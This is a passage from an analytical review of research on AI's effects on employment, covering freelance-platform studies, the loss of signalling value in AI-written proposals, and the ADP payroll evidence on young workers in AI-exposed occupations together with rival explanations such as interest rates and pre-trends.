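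Some measured moves can also be noise. In slides from October 2024, the same researchers counted a freelancer as having changed field if the most common specialty among their bids differed from that of the previous three months. If each of a freelancer's bids has a 60% chance of being in one field and a 40% chance of being in another, the second field will get the most bids 21% of the time with 15 bids and 35% of the time with three. Since freelancers placed fewer bids after ChatGPT's release, some would appear to change field more often even if their plans stayed the same.

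Bidding on a larger contract also doesn't necessarily raise a freelancer's income, because the freelancer may lose the bid. Small jobs were also disappearing faster than large ones, which shifts bids towards larger contracts even if nobody changes strategy. This shift is probably modest. If clients post equal numbers of small and large jobs, and posts then fall by 26% for small jobs and 17% for large ones, as Liu and colleagues found for low-budget and high-budget work, the share of large jobs rises only from 50% to 53%.

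### Budgets, bids, rates and payments

Platform data contain at least four different things that people call a price:

| Record | What it measures | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Posted budget | What a client offers before anyone applies | Whether anyone took the job, and for how much |
| Bid | What a freelancer asks for | Whether the client accepted |
| Hourly rate | The price of an hour of work | How much the freelancer gets done in an hour |
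| Amount paid | What the client paid for the whole job | Hours on fixed-price jobs, and the quality of the work |

The OpenAI–Upwork study that compared ChatGPT use with job posts shows how much the choice of measure matters. Chin and colleagues classed a post as AI-related if it asked for AI skills, required AI tools or involved improving AI output. Fixed-price budgets were about 52% higher for these posts than for others in the same category and month, but posted hourly rates were only 1.5% higher. On hourly contracts that led to recorded work, freelancers worked 41% more hours in the first 90 days if the job was AI-related.

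These numbers are consistent if AI-related projects are bigger, a reading Chin and colleagues also favour. An hourly AI-related contract has a 1.5% higher rate and 41% more hours, so it costs about 43% more, which is most of the 52% gap. The 52% is therefore not a wage premium, and even the remaining gap can't be attributed to AI. Matching by category and month still compares a $300 repair to a web page with a $3,000 project to connect a chatbot to a shop's order system, and the clients who want the chatbot may be larger firms that pay more for everything. Budgets are also offers rather than payments. To find a premium, a researcher would need to track whether the same freelancers charge more per hour when they take on AI-related work than they did before.

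Averages have another problem, which arises when the set of freelancers changes. Suppose 60 freelancers charge $20 an hour and 40 charge $50, so the average is $32. AI takes over simple work and 30 of the cheaper freelancers leave. The average of those who remain is

$$\frac{30 \times 20 + 40 \times 50}{70} \approx 37$$

dollars, a rise of 16%, although nobody changed a price. This composition effect can even hide a price cut. If everyone who stayed had also lowered their rate by 10%, the average would still have risen, to about $33.

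Departures can also lower the average. If 20 of the $50 freelancers leave and all the cheaper ones stay, it drops to $27.50. This could happen in practice, since Qiao and colleagues found that experienced translators lost more work than inexperienced ones and suggest that some were choosing to leave. Researchers usually address this by tracking the same people, but the jobs those people do can change. Rajpal (2026), in *From Producing to Validating*, reports from interviews that clients now hire freelancers to correct AI drafts and pay less for this than they used to pay for original work. This is a position paper drawing on an unfinished study, so it can't show how common the practice is. If it is common, a writer's average pay per job could fall because correcting a draft is a smaller job, even if the price of writing stayed the same.

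Hui and colleagues give one of the few hints about what freelancers were actually paid. They divided monthly income by the number of jobs and found that high-quality freelancers, who charge more, did not lower their prices significantly after AI arrived. Among writers who had any work in a given month, jobs fell by 4.7% and income by 5.1%, so pay per job seems to have changed little. The income estimate is too imprecise to rule out a noticeable change in either direction, and it excludes writers who got no work that month.

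### When proposals stop revealing skill

AI can also change pay and hiring without taking over any paid task, because freelancers use it to write job applications. On Freelancer.com, they apply with a short written proposal and a bid. Before ChatGPT, a proposal tailored to the job was what economists call a signal, because writing one took effort and the people willing to make that effort tended to be better at the work.

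Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, measured how well this signal worked for coding jobs. They used a language model to rate how closely each proposal was tailored to the job post, and click data to measure how long the applicant spent on it. Before language models were widely used, a rating one standard deviation higher improved the chance of being hired as much as cutting the bid by $26, in a sample where bids ran from $30 to $250. Tailored proposals also predicted that the freelancer would complete the job. In April 2023, Freelancer.com introduced a tool that writes proposals. Among proposals written with it, the better-tailored ones took less effort. After such tools spread, tailoring no longer predicted whether the person hired would finish the job, and clients became much less willing to pay extra for it.

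This lowers pay. For example, two coders might bid $120 and $80 for the same job, where the client would value the first coder's work at $97 more, the gap that Galdin and Silbert estimate between freelancers at the 80th and 20th percentiles of ability. If the proposals show this difference, the client pays the extra $40 for the better coder. But when both proposals look excellent, the client can't tell who is better and hires the cheaper one. The price paid falls by a third and the better coder loses the job, even though a person still writes all the code.

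Ratings and other visible characteristics explain only about 3% of the estimated variation in freelancers' ability, so reputation on the site does little to replace the lost signal. Galdin and Silbert estimated a model of the market from the years before ChatGPT, then simulated it with no signals at all. In the simulation, clients hired freelancers in the top fifth of ability 19% less often and those in the bottom fifth 14% more often. Average pay fell by 5% and the share of posts that led to a hire fell by 1.5%, reducing freelancers' total pay by about 6%. Clients as a group were slightly better off, because lower prices more than made up for worse hires.

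The simulation is an extreme case, since real clients can still hold interviews, set small tests or rehire people they know. It also holds AI's other effects fixed. But researchers who found the same 6% fall in earnings would probably attribute it to substitution. Comparing exposed with unexposed occupations removes this effect only if proposals lost their value equally in both groups. The mechanism might help explain why top-rated writers on Upwork were also hurt, though nobody has tested that.

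Evidence on individual applicants mostly fits this account. Cui, Dias and Ye (2025), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, found that access to Freelancer.com's tool made cover letters more tailored and increased the chance of a callback, and that people who had written weaker letters improved the most. An applicant with the tool can gain even if the total number of jobs doesn't rise. *Labor market signals* (2026) found that language models improved cover letters without bringing more interview invitations. When recruiters learned that applicants used such tools, they put more weight on good letters written by people.

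### Freelancers who leave or use AI themselves

Freelancers who leave a platform can drop out of the data. Hui and colleagues collected profiles in April 2023, so their sample excludes anyone who had closed an account by then. If 100 writers each have one job a month, 20 quit and the other 80 lose 5% of their work, the group loses 24% of its jobs, but a sample of those who stayed shows a loss of 5%. Occupations also come from the April 2023 profiles, so a writer who had relabelled themselves as a web developer by then is counted in the comparison group, along with the writing jobs they lost. Both errors make the estimated effect too small. However, people who leave Upwork may still earn money elsewhere.

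Departures also limit the fall in earnings for freelancers who stay. If demand falls by 30% and the number of freelancers falls by 10%, those who remain have on average 22% less work, compared with 30% less if nobody had left.

Freelancers' own use of AI also makes their pay hard to interpret, because platforms don't record how long a fixed-price job takes. Suppose a freelancer used to charge $300 for a website that took ten hours. With AI it takes five, and competition pushes the price down to $200. Recorded pay per job falls by a third, but pay per hour, which isn't recorded, rises from $30 to $40. Whether the freelancer is better off depends on whether clients have other jobs to fill the free hours. On an hourly contract at the old rate, the same speed-up would cut the payment to $150 and look like a fall in demand. A researcher who sees only payments and numbers of jobs can't distinguish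 a lower wage from shorter hours or faster work.

Interviews with freelancers in poorer countries, who often compete on price for this kind of work, suggest that all of this is happening at once. For *Using the Tool That Replaces You*, Hasan (2026) interviewed 30 online freelancers in Bangladesh in mid-2025. Twenty-one used AI in their work, 16 said it was replacing freelance work, and 13 said both. Hasan calls their position an "adoption bind" because each person uses AI to keep up, but the market pays less for the work when competitors and clients have the same tools. One search-engine specialist described clients who justified lower offers by saying, "I can do this with AI, too." Clients can bargain this way without using AI, so prices can fall even if AI replaces no work.

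The same interviews show how hard it is to attribute a fall in prices to AI. A former graphic designer said freelancers once had an informal rule against making a logo for less than $5, but now charge $1 to $3. He first blamed inexperienced freelancers who underbid, and only then AI and template sites such as Canva. He had since moved into academic writing, which platform studies usually class as more exposed to AI. Only three of the 30 interviewees described price pressure directly, and all 30 still had active profiles, so the interviews also missed people whom AI or cheap competition had driven out.

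For *AI-Driven Transformation of Platform Work*, Latif (2026) surveyed 52 freelancers in Nairobi and interviewed 20 of them. They reported growing competition and changes in how they did their tasks. Freelancers also spend many hours on unpaid work, and Latif's model suggests that the time AI saves on this work could partly offset lower pay. For example, a freelancer who earns $300 from 30 paid hours and 10 unpaid ones makes $7.50 an hour. If AI halves the unpaid hours while pay falls to $280, the platform's records show a 7% loss, but the freelancer's earnings rise to $8 an hour.

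## Payroll records sorted by occupational exposure to AI

Falls in freelance work may not carry over to employees. Brynjolfsson and colleagues study employees using payroll records from US firms whose payrolls ADP processes, and the August 2026 revision of their paper includes data to June 2026. They find no widespread loss of jobs, but employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in occupations exposed to AI is 19% lower than if it had grown as fast as employment of the same age group in other occupations. They present this as a description of the labour market, not an estimate of what AI caused.

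### The sample and the five exposure groups

ADP runs payrolls for firms with over 26 million US workers. The main sample covers only 3.5 to 5 million employees a month because it is limited to full-time workers under 70 at firms with records in every month from January 2021 to June 2026. This balanced panel prevents a firm joining or leaving ADP from looking like hiring or layoffs. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Canaries Dashboard* uses a similar sample of about 25,000 firms to update the main results every month.

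ADP maps about 7,500 job titles to standard occupations. The researchers then give each occupation an exposure score that Tyna Eloundou and colleagues published in 2024, based on GPT-4's ratings of how susceptible each of the occupation's tasks is to language models. They sort the occupations into five groups by this score. Customer service representatives, accountants and software developers are in the most exposed fifth, while cleaners, warehouse labourers and home health aides are in the least exposed.

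The groups contain equal numbers of occupations but different numbers of workers. On the dashboard, the most exposed fifth of occupations accounts for 38.3% of employment and the least exposed fifth for 6.4%, so any comparison with the least exposed group relies on a small part of the workforce.

### Where the 19% comes from

Between November 2022 and June 2026, total employment in the sample rose by about 6%, and employment in the most exposed fifth by about 4%. Among 22- to 25-year-olds, employment fell about 11% in the two most exposed fifths and grew about 10% in the other three. For every 100 young workers at the start, the exposed occupations now have 89 and the others 110, so the shortfall is

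$$1 - \frac{0.89}{1.10} \approx 0.19$$

or 19%. This is not a 19% loss of jobs. Of the 21 jobs that separate 89 from 110, 11 disappeared and the other 10 are growth that didn't happen. Counting those 10 as an effect of AI requires parallel trends between young people's jobs in fields such as accounting and software and their jobs in fields such as nursing and warehousing.

The two exposed fifths had about 57% of this age group's jobs in November 2022. Their decline therefore reduced the group's employment by about 6%, growth elsewhere added back about 4%, and the group's total fell by 2%. On the dashboard, 22- to 25-year-olds make up 7.4% of all workers, so the 19% shortfall amounts to about 0.9% of the sample's employment in 2022. A large gap for young workers can therefore have no visible effect on total employment.

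Experienced workers have no comparable gap. Employment of people aged 35 to 49 in the two most exposed fifths of occupations grew by about 10%. This makes a general slump, such as a fall in demand for software, a less likely explanation, because it should have hurt older developers too. Causes that mainly affect people starting out, such as a hiring freeze, remain possible.

The gap has also widened, from 15% in July 2025 to 19% in June 2026. In the dashboard's June data, ADP Research found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds was 4.3% lower than a year earlier in highly exposed jobs and flat in the least exposed jobs. Richardson reported in *Canaries Dashboard* that the fall over the year to July was smaller, at 3%, but one month of data is too little to suggest a change of direction.

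### Fewer hires, not more departures

Headcount in an age group can fall because firms hire fewer people or because more people leave. Brynjolfsson and colleagues count a hire when a worker appears at a firm where they weren't working the month before, and a separation when a worker disappears from a firm. They divide each 12-month total by headcount at the start.

Since 2022, separation rates for young workers have fallen at least as much in the most exposed occupations as in the least exposed. Separations should have risen if firms were dismissing young staff and giving their work to AI. The gap that opened was in hiring rates. Workers also leave the group by turning 26 or by moving to an occupation with a different level of exposure, but neither flow changed much. Hosseini and Lichtinger also found fewer hires and fewer departures among junior staff at firms that adopt AI.

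A modest cut in hiring can quickly shrink a young age group. Suppose there are 100 workers aged 22 to 25. Each year 30 leave their employer, 25 turn 26, 5 turn 22 while already in the job, and firms hire 50, so the total stays at 100. If firms then hire 45 a year and people keep leaving the group at the same 55% rate, arrivals fall to 50 a year and the group shrinks towards 50/0.55, or about 91 workers. The 10% cut in hiring therefore lowers employment by about 9% without any dismissals. Older groups are less sensitive to hiring cuts because many of their members age into them.

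This arithmetic applies whatever the reason for the cut. Hiring and separation rates have fallen for all ages and exposure levels, and a general slowdown could hurt exposed occupations more because many require a degree, so people enter them at 22 or later. Brynjolfsson and colleagues acknowledge this problem, but they find a similar divergence in occupations where few workers have degrees and among 18- to 21-year-olds. Entry depends less on finishing college in both groups.

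Low separation rates could hide a rise in layoffs if resignations fell, because the records don't show why a worker left. A California study of unemployment claims, which the researchers cite, found suggestive evidence of more layoffs among exposed workers with degrees. Fewer resignations also lower hiring, because firms have fewer vacancies to fill. That alone can't explain the gap, though, because a firm that hires one fewer person for each extra person who stays keeps the same headcount.

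### Why base pay has not moved

After adjusting for inflation, annual base pay has followed much the same path in all five exposure groups, for both young and older workers. We might expect a different pattern if firms want fewer young accountants, for example, because lower demand could reduce their pay.

A composition effect could hide a pay cut. When hiring slows, the young people still on the payroll have been there longer on average and earn more. Brynjolfsson and colleagues therefore looked separately at new hires and at people who stayed with their employer. Among those who stayed, pay grew a little more slowly in exposed jobs at all ages. Young new hires' starting pay showed no obvious relationship with exposure. This is good evidence against a hidden pay cut, although starting pay could also have held steady if firms became choosier and paid better candidates what they used to pay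 average ones.

The researchers suggest that pay may adjust slowly. They also cite a theory by David Autor and Neil Thompson in which the effect on pay depends on which tasks AI takes over. If AI does the easy parts of a job, the remaining work requires more expertise, and pay can rise while employment falls. If AI does the expert parts, pay can fall. A mixture of the two could leave average pay unchanged. A third possibility is that employers can't cut starting pay much because young people can earn the same elsewhere, so weaker demand in some occupations mostly moves them to other ones.

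Base pay also leaves out bonuses, commissions, overtime and shares. These are largest in the high-income occupations most exposed to AI, so total pay there may have changed in ways that base pay doesn't show.

### Automation and complementarity

The exposure score doesn't distinguish between AI that does a task for a worker and AI that helps the worker do it. To separate the two, Brynjolfsson and colleagues use the Anthropic Economic Index, which matches conversations with Anthropic's model Claude to occupational tasks. The index labels a conversation as automation if the user hands over the whole task or only passes back results such as error messages. It labels a conversation as complementary if the user refines a draft with Claude, learns about a subject or checks their own work. A conversation can also fit neither category.

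Each occupation then gets an automation score and a complementarity score. Accountants and receptionists score high on automation, and chief executives and registered nurses on complementarity. A regression includes both scores along with total Claude use. The table gives the change in employment growth, in percentage points, for each one-standard-deviation rise in a score:

| Age | Automation | Complementarity |
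|---|---|---|
| 22–25 | −9.8 | +1.6 |
| 26–30 | −3.6 | +1.0 |
| 41–49 | −0.8 | +2.4 |
| 50 and over | −0.6 | +1.5 |

The automation estimates are statistically significant at the 5% level only for the two youngest groups in the table, and the complementarity estimates only for ages 41 to 49. Complementary use is associated with rising employment for some experienced workers, but there is no clear sign that it helps young ones. Later releases of the index give similar results, including an automation estimate of −8.4 points for ages 22 to 25.

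The researchers regard this age pattern as their most direct evidence about the mechanism. It is better evidence than the overall gap because it is not obvious why a rise in interest rates would hit young people hardest in jobs where Claude users delegate tasks. But the labels are based on how people use a chatbot and don't measure what their employers do with the time saved.

### What happens when the regression adds controls

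Exposed occupations differ from others in more than their exposure. To test this, Brynjolfsson and colleagues calculate the growth in young employment in each of 608 occupations from November 2022 to June 2026 and regress it on the occupation's exposure group:

$$g_o = a + \sum_{q=2}^{5} b_q\,\mathbf{1}[o \in q] + c'X_o + e_o$$

Here $g_o$ is growth in occupation $o$, $q$ is an exposure fifth and $X_o$ contains the controls. The coefficient $b_5$ compares the most exposed fifth with the least exposed. Larger occupations get more weight. The sample for this test includes only firms with records since January 2018, so that the researchers can also examine earlier trends.

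The middle column below gives $b_5$ with its standard error. The last column subtracts the coefficient for the middle fifth, $b_3$, to compare the most exposed occupations with moderately exposed ones:

| Controls | Most exposed against least exposed | Most exposed against middle fifth |
|---|---|---|
| None | −0.179 (0.036) | −0.166 |
| Interest-rate exposure | −0.178 (0.041) | −0.167 |
| Remote work | −0.152 (0.046) | −0.142 |
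| College share | −0.091 (0.053) | −0.140 |
| All three | −0.080 (0.057) | −0.136 |

With no controls, employment of young workers grew 17.9 percentage points less in the most exposed fifth than in the least exposed. Controlling for an occupation's sensitivity to interest rates barely changes this estimate, and controlling for remote work lowers it slightly. Technology jobs don't drive the result either, since the estimate in the panel that starts in 2021 is −0.193 for all occupations and −0.190 without computer occupations.

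Controlling for the share of an occupation's workers with a college degree matters much more, halving the estimate. With all three controls, the estimate is no longer statistically significant. Its 95% interval runs from about −0.19 to +0.03, which includes both zero and the estimate without controls.

If something other than AI hurt the market for educated young workers, such as lost learning during the pandemic, then controlling for education removes a bias and the estimate near −0.09 is better. But if AI is best at work that relies on knowledge from textbooks and courses, which is also the work that requires degrees, then the control removes part of AI's own effect and −0.18 is better. Brynjolfsson and colleagues treat the two numbers as the ends of a range.

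Splitting the occupations by education gives some support to both explanations, AI and a general slump in graduate jobs. In occupations where over 70% of workers have degrees, employment of young workers fell overall, with only small differences between more and less exposed occupations, as a graduate slump would predict. But among occupations where fewer than 30% have degrees, the most exposed still shrank while the least exposed grew, which a graduate slump can't explain.

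The last column of the table suggests that the choice of comparison group also matters. No occupation in the least exposed fifth has a college share above 35%, so none is comparable to software development or law. The middle fifth includes nurses and teachers as well as truck drivers, so its education levels overlap more with those of exposed occupations. When the middle fifth is the comparison group, controlling for college share shrinks the gap by only about a sixth. The published tables don't give standard errors for this comparison, and health care and teaching may have grown for reasons unrelated to AI. Still, education probably explains less of the gap than the drop from −0.179 to −0.091 implies.

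The researchers also had a language model score job titles for how much they rely on codified knowledge, found in books and manuals, and on tacit knowledge, gained through practice. Employment of young workers grew more slowly in occupations that rely on codified knowledge. This fits the idea that AI replaces book learning, but the pattern is no longer significant after controlling for the share of college graduates, so we can't tell from it which reading is right.

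In the longer panel, exposed occupations gained on the others early in the pandemic, then lost ground, and were back near their 2018–2019 position by November 2022. They later fell well below that position, so a return to normal after the pandemic can't explain the whole gap.

### Surviving firms and missing job titles

A balanced panel includes only firms that stay in the data throughout, and firms that survive tend to grow. Employment in the panel rose 6.3%, about twice the 3.1% growth in national payrolls over the same months. When the researchers let firms enter and leave, employment in the ADP sample fell 3.7%, partly because a firm that changes payroll provider looks like one that closed. The panel's growth is therefore weak evidence that AI hasn't displaced workers across the economy, although the national figures don't show widespread losses either.

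New firms are a bigger concern for the gap between occupations, because the panel excludes every firm founded after January 2021. Suppose the firms in the panel employed 1,000 young workers in exposed jobs in 2022 and employ 890 now, but start-ups have hired another 60. Young workers' employment in exposed jobs would then have fallen by 5%, not 11%. If the start-ups hired nobody for less exposed jobs, the gap would be 14% rather than 19%.

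Brynjolfsson and colleagues found similar patterns in a sample that firms could enter and leave, but their data include few firms with under 10 employees and so would miss many start-ups. New firms may still offset little of the fall if those built around AI have smaller, more senior teams.

Job titles are missing for about 30% of workers. Earlier versions dropped them. The August 2026 version fills each gap with the worker's most recent known occupation or, if there is none, the next one on record. The choice affects the size of the decline. By June 2026, employment among young workers in the most exposed fifth stood at 92% of its November 2022 level with the gaps left unfilled, 93% when the researchers used only earlier titles, and 88% when they also used later ones.

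The drop to 88% may be partly an artefact of filling in missing job titles from later records. A title recorded in 2024 can replace one missing in 2022, but no later record exists to replace one missing in the final month. The method therefore adds workers to the start of the period and none to the end, which makes employment appear to fall. This should happen in every exposure group, so the 19% gap is probably less affected than the 11% decline. Reporting the gap under all three methods would show how much it is affected.

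### Larger gaps than in national surveys

The American Community Survey, a large annual Census Bureau survey, shows a much smaller gap than the ADP records. From 2022 to 2024, employment of young workers grew 2.2 percentage points less in the most exposed fifth than in the least exposed (difference −2.2, 95% interval −5.5 to +1.1). The ADP gap over the same period was 13.2 points. Limiting the survey to full-time employees, as in the ADP sample, barely changes its estimate.

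The two sources agree closely in professional services, information and finance, where the gap between exposed and other jobs is 23.1 points in ADP and 21.3 in the survey. They disagree most in education, health and public administration, where exposed jobs fell behind by 7.4 points in ADP but pulled ahead by 24.5 in the survey.

The mix of industries explains little of the difference. Professional services, information and finance account for 34% of young workers in ADP and 22% in the survey. Averaging ADP's gaps across five broad sectors gives about 12.6 points with ADP's industry mix and 10.9 with the survey's, still far above the survey's gap of 2.2 points. Changes in how the Census Bureau weights its respondents account for some of the rest. Counting respondents without weights raises the survey's gap to 4.7 points.

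ADP's young workers are also more likely to have exposed jobs. About 57% of them work in the two most exposed fifths of occupations, compared with roughly 38% in the survey. If employment of 22- to 25-year-olds had fallen 11% in exposed jobs and grown 10% in others nationwide, their total employment would have grown by about 2% with the survey's mix of jobs, instead of falling by 2% with ADP's.

The Current Population Survey includes only 23 to 48 software developers aged 22 to 25 in any month, too few to resolve the disagreement. It is more useful for broad groups. *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (Fairlie and Wu, 2026) used it and found no significant rise in recent graduates' unemployment in the summer of 2026. That doesn't contradict the payroll data, because a graduate who can't get a job in software may take one in a less exposed occupation and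 never count as unemployed.

### How the headline went from 13% to 19%

The study's best-known number has changed with each major version, partly because the researchers changed what they measure:

| Version | Data to | Headline gap | What it compares |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | July 2025 | 13% | Most and least exposed fifths, within firms |
| November 2025 | September 2025 | 16% | Most and least exposed fifths, within firms |
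| August 2026, restated | July 2025 | 15% | Top two fifths and bottom three, no controls |
| August 2026 | June 2026 | 19% | Top two fifths and bottom three, no controls |

The rise from 13% to 16% came from adding two months of data, and the rise from 15% to 19% came from adding another eleven. The change from 16% to 19% reflects both new data and a new measure, so it doesn't mean that the gap grew by three points.

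For the 13% in the first version, Brynjolfsson and colleagues used a regression that compares workers of the same age at the same firm:

$$\ln E[y_{fqt}] = \alpha_{fq} + \beta_{ft} + \gamma_{qt}$$

Here $y_{fqt}$ is the number of young workers at firm $f$ in month $t$ whose jobs are in exposure fifth $q$. The term $\beta_{ft}$ removes shocks common to the whole firm, as in Hosseini and Lichtinger's comparison of juniors with seniors. The coefficient $\gamma_{qt}$ measures how far employment in exposed jobs fell behind employment in the least exposed ones.

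Both of the early headline figures look slightly too high. In the November 2025 version, Brynjolfsson and colleagues report a decline of 15 log points, which is a fall of 14%. The 16% figure results from converting the 15 log points as a rise instead of a fall. The same error turns a decline of 12 log points, which is a fall of 11%, into 13%.

The old measure now gives a weaker result for the most exposed fifth. For the August 2026 version, the researchers improved the matching of ADP's occupations to exposure scores and filled in missing job titles. Under the original rules for including firms, the estimate for this group went from −11.7 log points in the first version to −5.3, which is no longer statistically significant. For the next most exposed fifth, it went from −10.5 to −12.8. Looser rules that admit smaller firms give −6.8 and −11.3 respectively, both significant.

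If the researchers had kept their original measure, their headline figure would have dropped to about 5% in a year when the simpler gap widened to 19%. In their summary of the revision, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) write that the estimates with firm controls still point in the same direction but have become more sensitive to how they set up the regression. They prefer the new measure because it involves no modelling, although it depends on where they divide the five groups.

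A smaller gap within firms suggests that part of the 19% comes from differences between firms: exposed young people work at companies that have hired few young people of any kind. Whether that part is an effect of AI depends on why those companies hired so few. If a software firm needs fewer juniors in every department because of AI, the regression removes that effect along with the effect of any ordinary slump. The within-firm estimate also depends on firms that employ young people in jobs with very different exposure, such as a manufacturer with both accountants and forklift drivers. A software company with no young workers in the least exposed occupations adds nothing to that comparison, even though AI may have changed hiring most at such companies.

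## Rival explanations for the fall in young workers' jobs

The payroll records show a fall in young workers' jobs in occupations exposed to AI, but other things changed for those occupations too. The Federal Reserve began raising interest rates in March 2022, technology companies ended a pandemic hiring boom, and many office jobs became partly or fully remote. Several studies argue that such changes explain the decline better than AI does, either because it began before ChatGPT's release or because it follows interest rates or remote work more closely than exposure to AI.

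### Job postings and unemployment claims before ChatGPT

Iscenko and Curto Millet (2026), in *Looking for the Ladder*, used 238 million US job postings from the data company Lightcast and the same exposure scores as Brynjolfsson and colleagues. Postings in the most exposed fifth of occupations peaked in March and April 2022 and fell sharply for the rest of the year. Iscenko and Curto Millet argue that employment of young people fell later, as workers aged out of the youngest group and firms didn't replace them. In their example, an occupation has equal numbers of workers at every age from 22 to 65 and hires nobody for a year. Its 22-to-25 group shrinks by a quarter, while every older group stays the same size.

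They also doubt that companies could have reacted to ChatGPT so fast. Almost half of the fall in young people's software and customer service jobs had happened by June 2023, two months before OpenAI launched a version of ChatGPT with privacy guarantees for businesses.

Both authors work at Google, which sells AI and has an interest in this conclusion. But economists at the New York Fed reached a similar one with a different exposure score, based partly on how people use Claude. Their *Do Job Postings Show Early Labor-Market Effects of AI?* (Liberty Street Economics, 2026) reports that postings for exposed occupations began to fall behind other postings before 2022, with no clear further break after ChatGPT's release. Both studies found that postings for junior and senior roles in exposed occupations fell roughly in parallel. This suggests a general hiring slowdown, which would still hurt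 young people most.

The delay between postings and employment explains less well why the ADP gap is still growing. The New York Fed economists found that the gap in postings stabilised after 2023. Suppose hiring stopped falling by mid-2023 and 55% of young workers leave their age group or employer each year, as in the earlier example. About 80% of the eventual fall in employment would have happened by mid-2025 and 91% by mid-2026, so a gap of 15% would have grown to about 17%. The ADP gap grew from 15% to 19%. On these assumptions, the delay accounts for about half of the recent widening, and the rest must come from something that was still reducing hiring after 2023.

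Frank, Javadian Sabet and colleagues (2026), in *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT*, used unemployment insurance claims from January 2015 to October 2025 to estimate the share of workers claiming benefits in each of 22 broad occupation groups. This share is usually much lower in AI-exposed groups, such as computing, than in groups like construction. The difference grew during the pandemic and shrank from early 2022, as claims in exposed groups rose from an unusually low level. After ChatGPT's release, claims in those groups levelled off.

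Unemployment claims are a poor test of the payroll result, though, because they count people who have lost a job, and young people's employment fell mainly because employers hired fewer of them. A graduate who never gets a first job usually can't claim. Frank and colleagues therefore also studied 10.6 million LinkedIn profiles and found that graduates from 2021 onward entered jobs highly exposed to AI at lower rates than earlier graduates. The shortfall began months before ChatGPT's release, which makes it harder to argue that AI was the original cause.

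They also found that, after the release, graduates whose courses overlapped more with what language models can do found their first jobs faster. If AI were replacing those skills, we might expect these graduates to take longer. But the analysis excludes graduates who had no job within three years, so it could miss the people AI hurt most.

### A break in young workers' hiring

Tucker (2026), in *You're (not) Hired*, a US Census Bureau working paper, found a different pattern in government records that match workers to their employers. These records cover much more of the economy than one payroll company's data, but they list each worker's industry rather than occupation. Tucker therefore sorted combinations of industry and state by their exposure to AI.

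In the fifth of industries most exposed to AI, hiring of 22- to 24-year-olds dropped immediately after ChatGPT's release and stayed low. Over the next ten quarters, employment in this age group fell by 12% in those industries, after regression adjustment, but held steady in less exposed ones. Exposure is linked to weaker youth employment in most sectors, so a technology slump doesn't fully explain the fall. Young people's earnings growth also slowed slightly in the most exposed industries.

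The hiring rate had largely recovered by early 2025, but only because employment had shrunk. For example, if an industry with 100 young workers hires 50 a year, its hiring rate is 50%. If it later has 88 young workers and hires 44, the rate is again 50%, although it hires 12% fewer people.

Tucker's result can be consistent with the earlier fall in postings. In early 2022, many firms were advertising jobs they couldn't fill, so withdrawing those ads would not have reduced hires at first. Tucker also compared young workers with older ones in the same industries. When ChatGPT came out, firms abruptly hired fewer young people to replace workers who had left, which a gradual trend would not produce.

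However, there is some evidence that trends in employment, hiring and departures had already shifted around the start of the pandemic. It comes from comparing young and older workers, in more and less exposed industries, before and after the release. Tucker discusses remote work and rising education levels as possible reasons for the shift. Part of the 12% may therefore reflect a change that began in 2020.

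The speed of the break also counts against the AI explanation, since few firms could have reorganised work around ChatGPT within a quarter. Firms might have stopped hiring in anticipation, but Frank and colleagues cite a randomised experiment that offers little support for this. Employers who saw evidence of what AI can do raised their estimates of how much white-collar work it could automate, but did not change their hiring plans to match.

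Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing*, accept that something other than AI probably caused part of the early decline. When they control for changes that affect a whole firm, the fall in exposed young workers' employment becomes significant only in 2024, a more plausible date for an effect of AI adoption. Affected firms may have first cut hiring of young people in all jobs and later cut it further in exposed jobs, which would fit both studies. But the 2024 date may not be reliable, because it comes from the within-firm regression that weakened considerably in the August 2026 revision.

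### How a pre-trend changes the estimate

If the gap was already widening before ChatGPT's release (a pre-trend), researchers can't attribute all of the later gap to ChatGPT without further argument. AI may still have had an effect, though. If a correction to pandemic hiring faded during 2023 while AI's effect grew, the gap might widen at a steady pace. AI's capabilities also improved gradually, so its effect on employment need not have begun abruptly.

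The size of the problem depends on what the earlier trend would have done next. If the gap changes by $\Delta$ points after the event, and the earlier trend would have changed it by $b$ points a month for $T$ months anyway, the corrected estimate is

$$\delta = \Delta - bT$$

Brynjolfsson and colleagues report enough ADP payroll data to compare the decline before and after ChatGPT's release. Relative to the least exposed fifth of occupations, young people's employment in the most exposed fifth rose about 13 points above its 2018–2019 level by mid-2020. It had fallen back to that level by November 2022, when ChatGPT was released, and had fallen about 17 points further by June 2026. The first fall averaged 0.45 points a month over roughly 29 months, and the second averaged 0.40 points a month over 43 months. Young people's relative employment in the most exposed occupations was therefore falling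 slightly faster before ChatGPT's release than after it.

| Assumed path without AI after November 2022 | Predicted change by June 2026 | Change left to explain |
|---|---|---|
| No further decline | 0 points | −17 points |
| Decline at half the earlier pace | −10 points | −7 points |
| Decline at the full earlier pace | −19 points | +2 points |

Adjusting for the full earlier trend leaves no fall to attribute to AI. But the straight line used for that trend fits the years before the pandemic badly. Extended back to mid-2018, it puts exposed occupations about 24 points above their 2018–2019 level, when they were near that level. A line from 2018–2019 to November 2022 would be almost flat and would leave the estimate at −17.

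The fall in young people's employment below its old level is evidence against a simple return to normal after the pandemic, but not against a lasting change such as remote work, which could keep reducing their employment. The choice of line therefore depends on what caused the earlier decline, which can't be determined from the payroll series alone.

### Interest rates

Higher interest rates make it more expensive for firms to borrow and invest, so they often hire less. Iscenko and Curto Millet argue that this hurt exposed occupations most because more of their workers are in sectors that are especially sensitive to the cost of capital. About 38% of workers in the most exposed fifth are in information, finance, and professional and technical services, compared with less than 2% in the least exposed fifth.

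Brynjolfsson and colleagues instead measure how employment in each occupation responded to changes in monetary policy, using estimates that Gregor Zens and two co-authors published in 2020. On this measure, occupations more exposed to AI are less sensitive to interest rates on average. Construction, for example, is very sensitive to rates but has little exposure to AI. This is why controlling for interest rates barely changes the ADP estimate.

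Iscenko and Curto Millet cite the same 2020 paper to support their own view, because it found that monetary policy has a larger effect on workers whose tasks are easy to automate. But tasks that were easy to automate before 2020 aren't necessarily those that language models do well. The estimates are also an imperfect control, because they group occupations coarsely, don't separate young workers from older ones and mostly reflect industries that produce goods. The rate rises of 2022 may have affected software companies in ways that earlier rises did not, for example by making it harder for start-ups to raise money.

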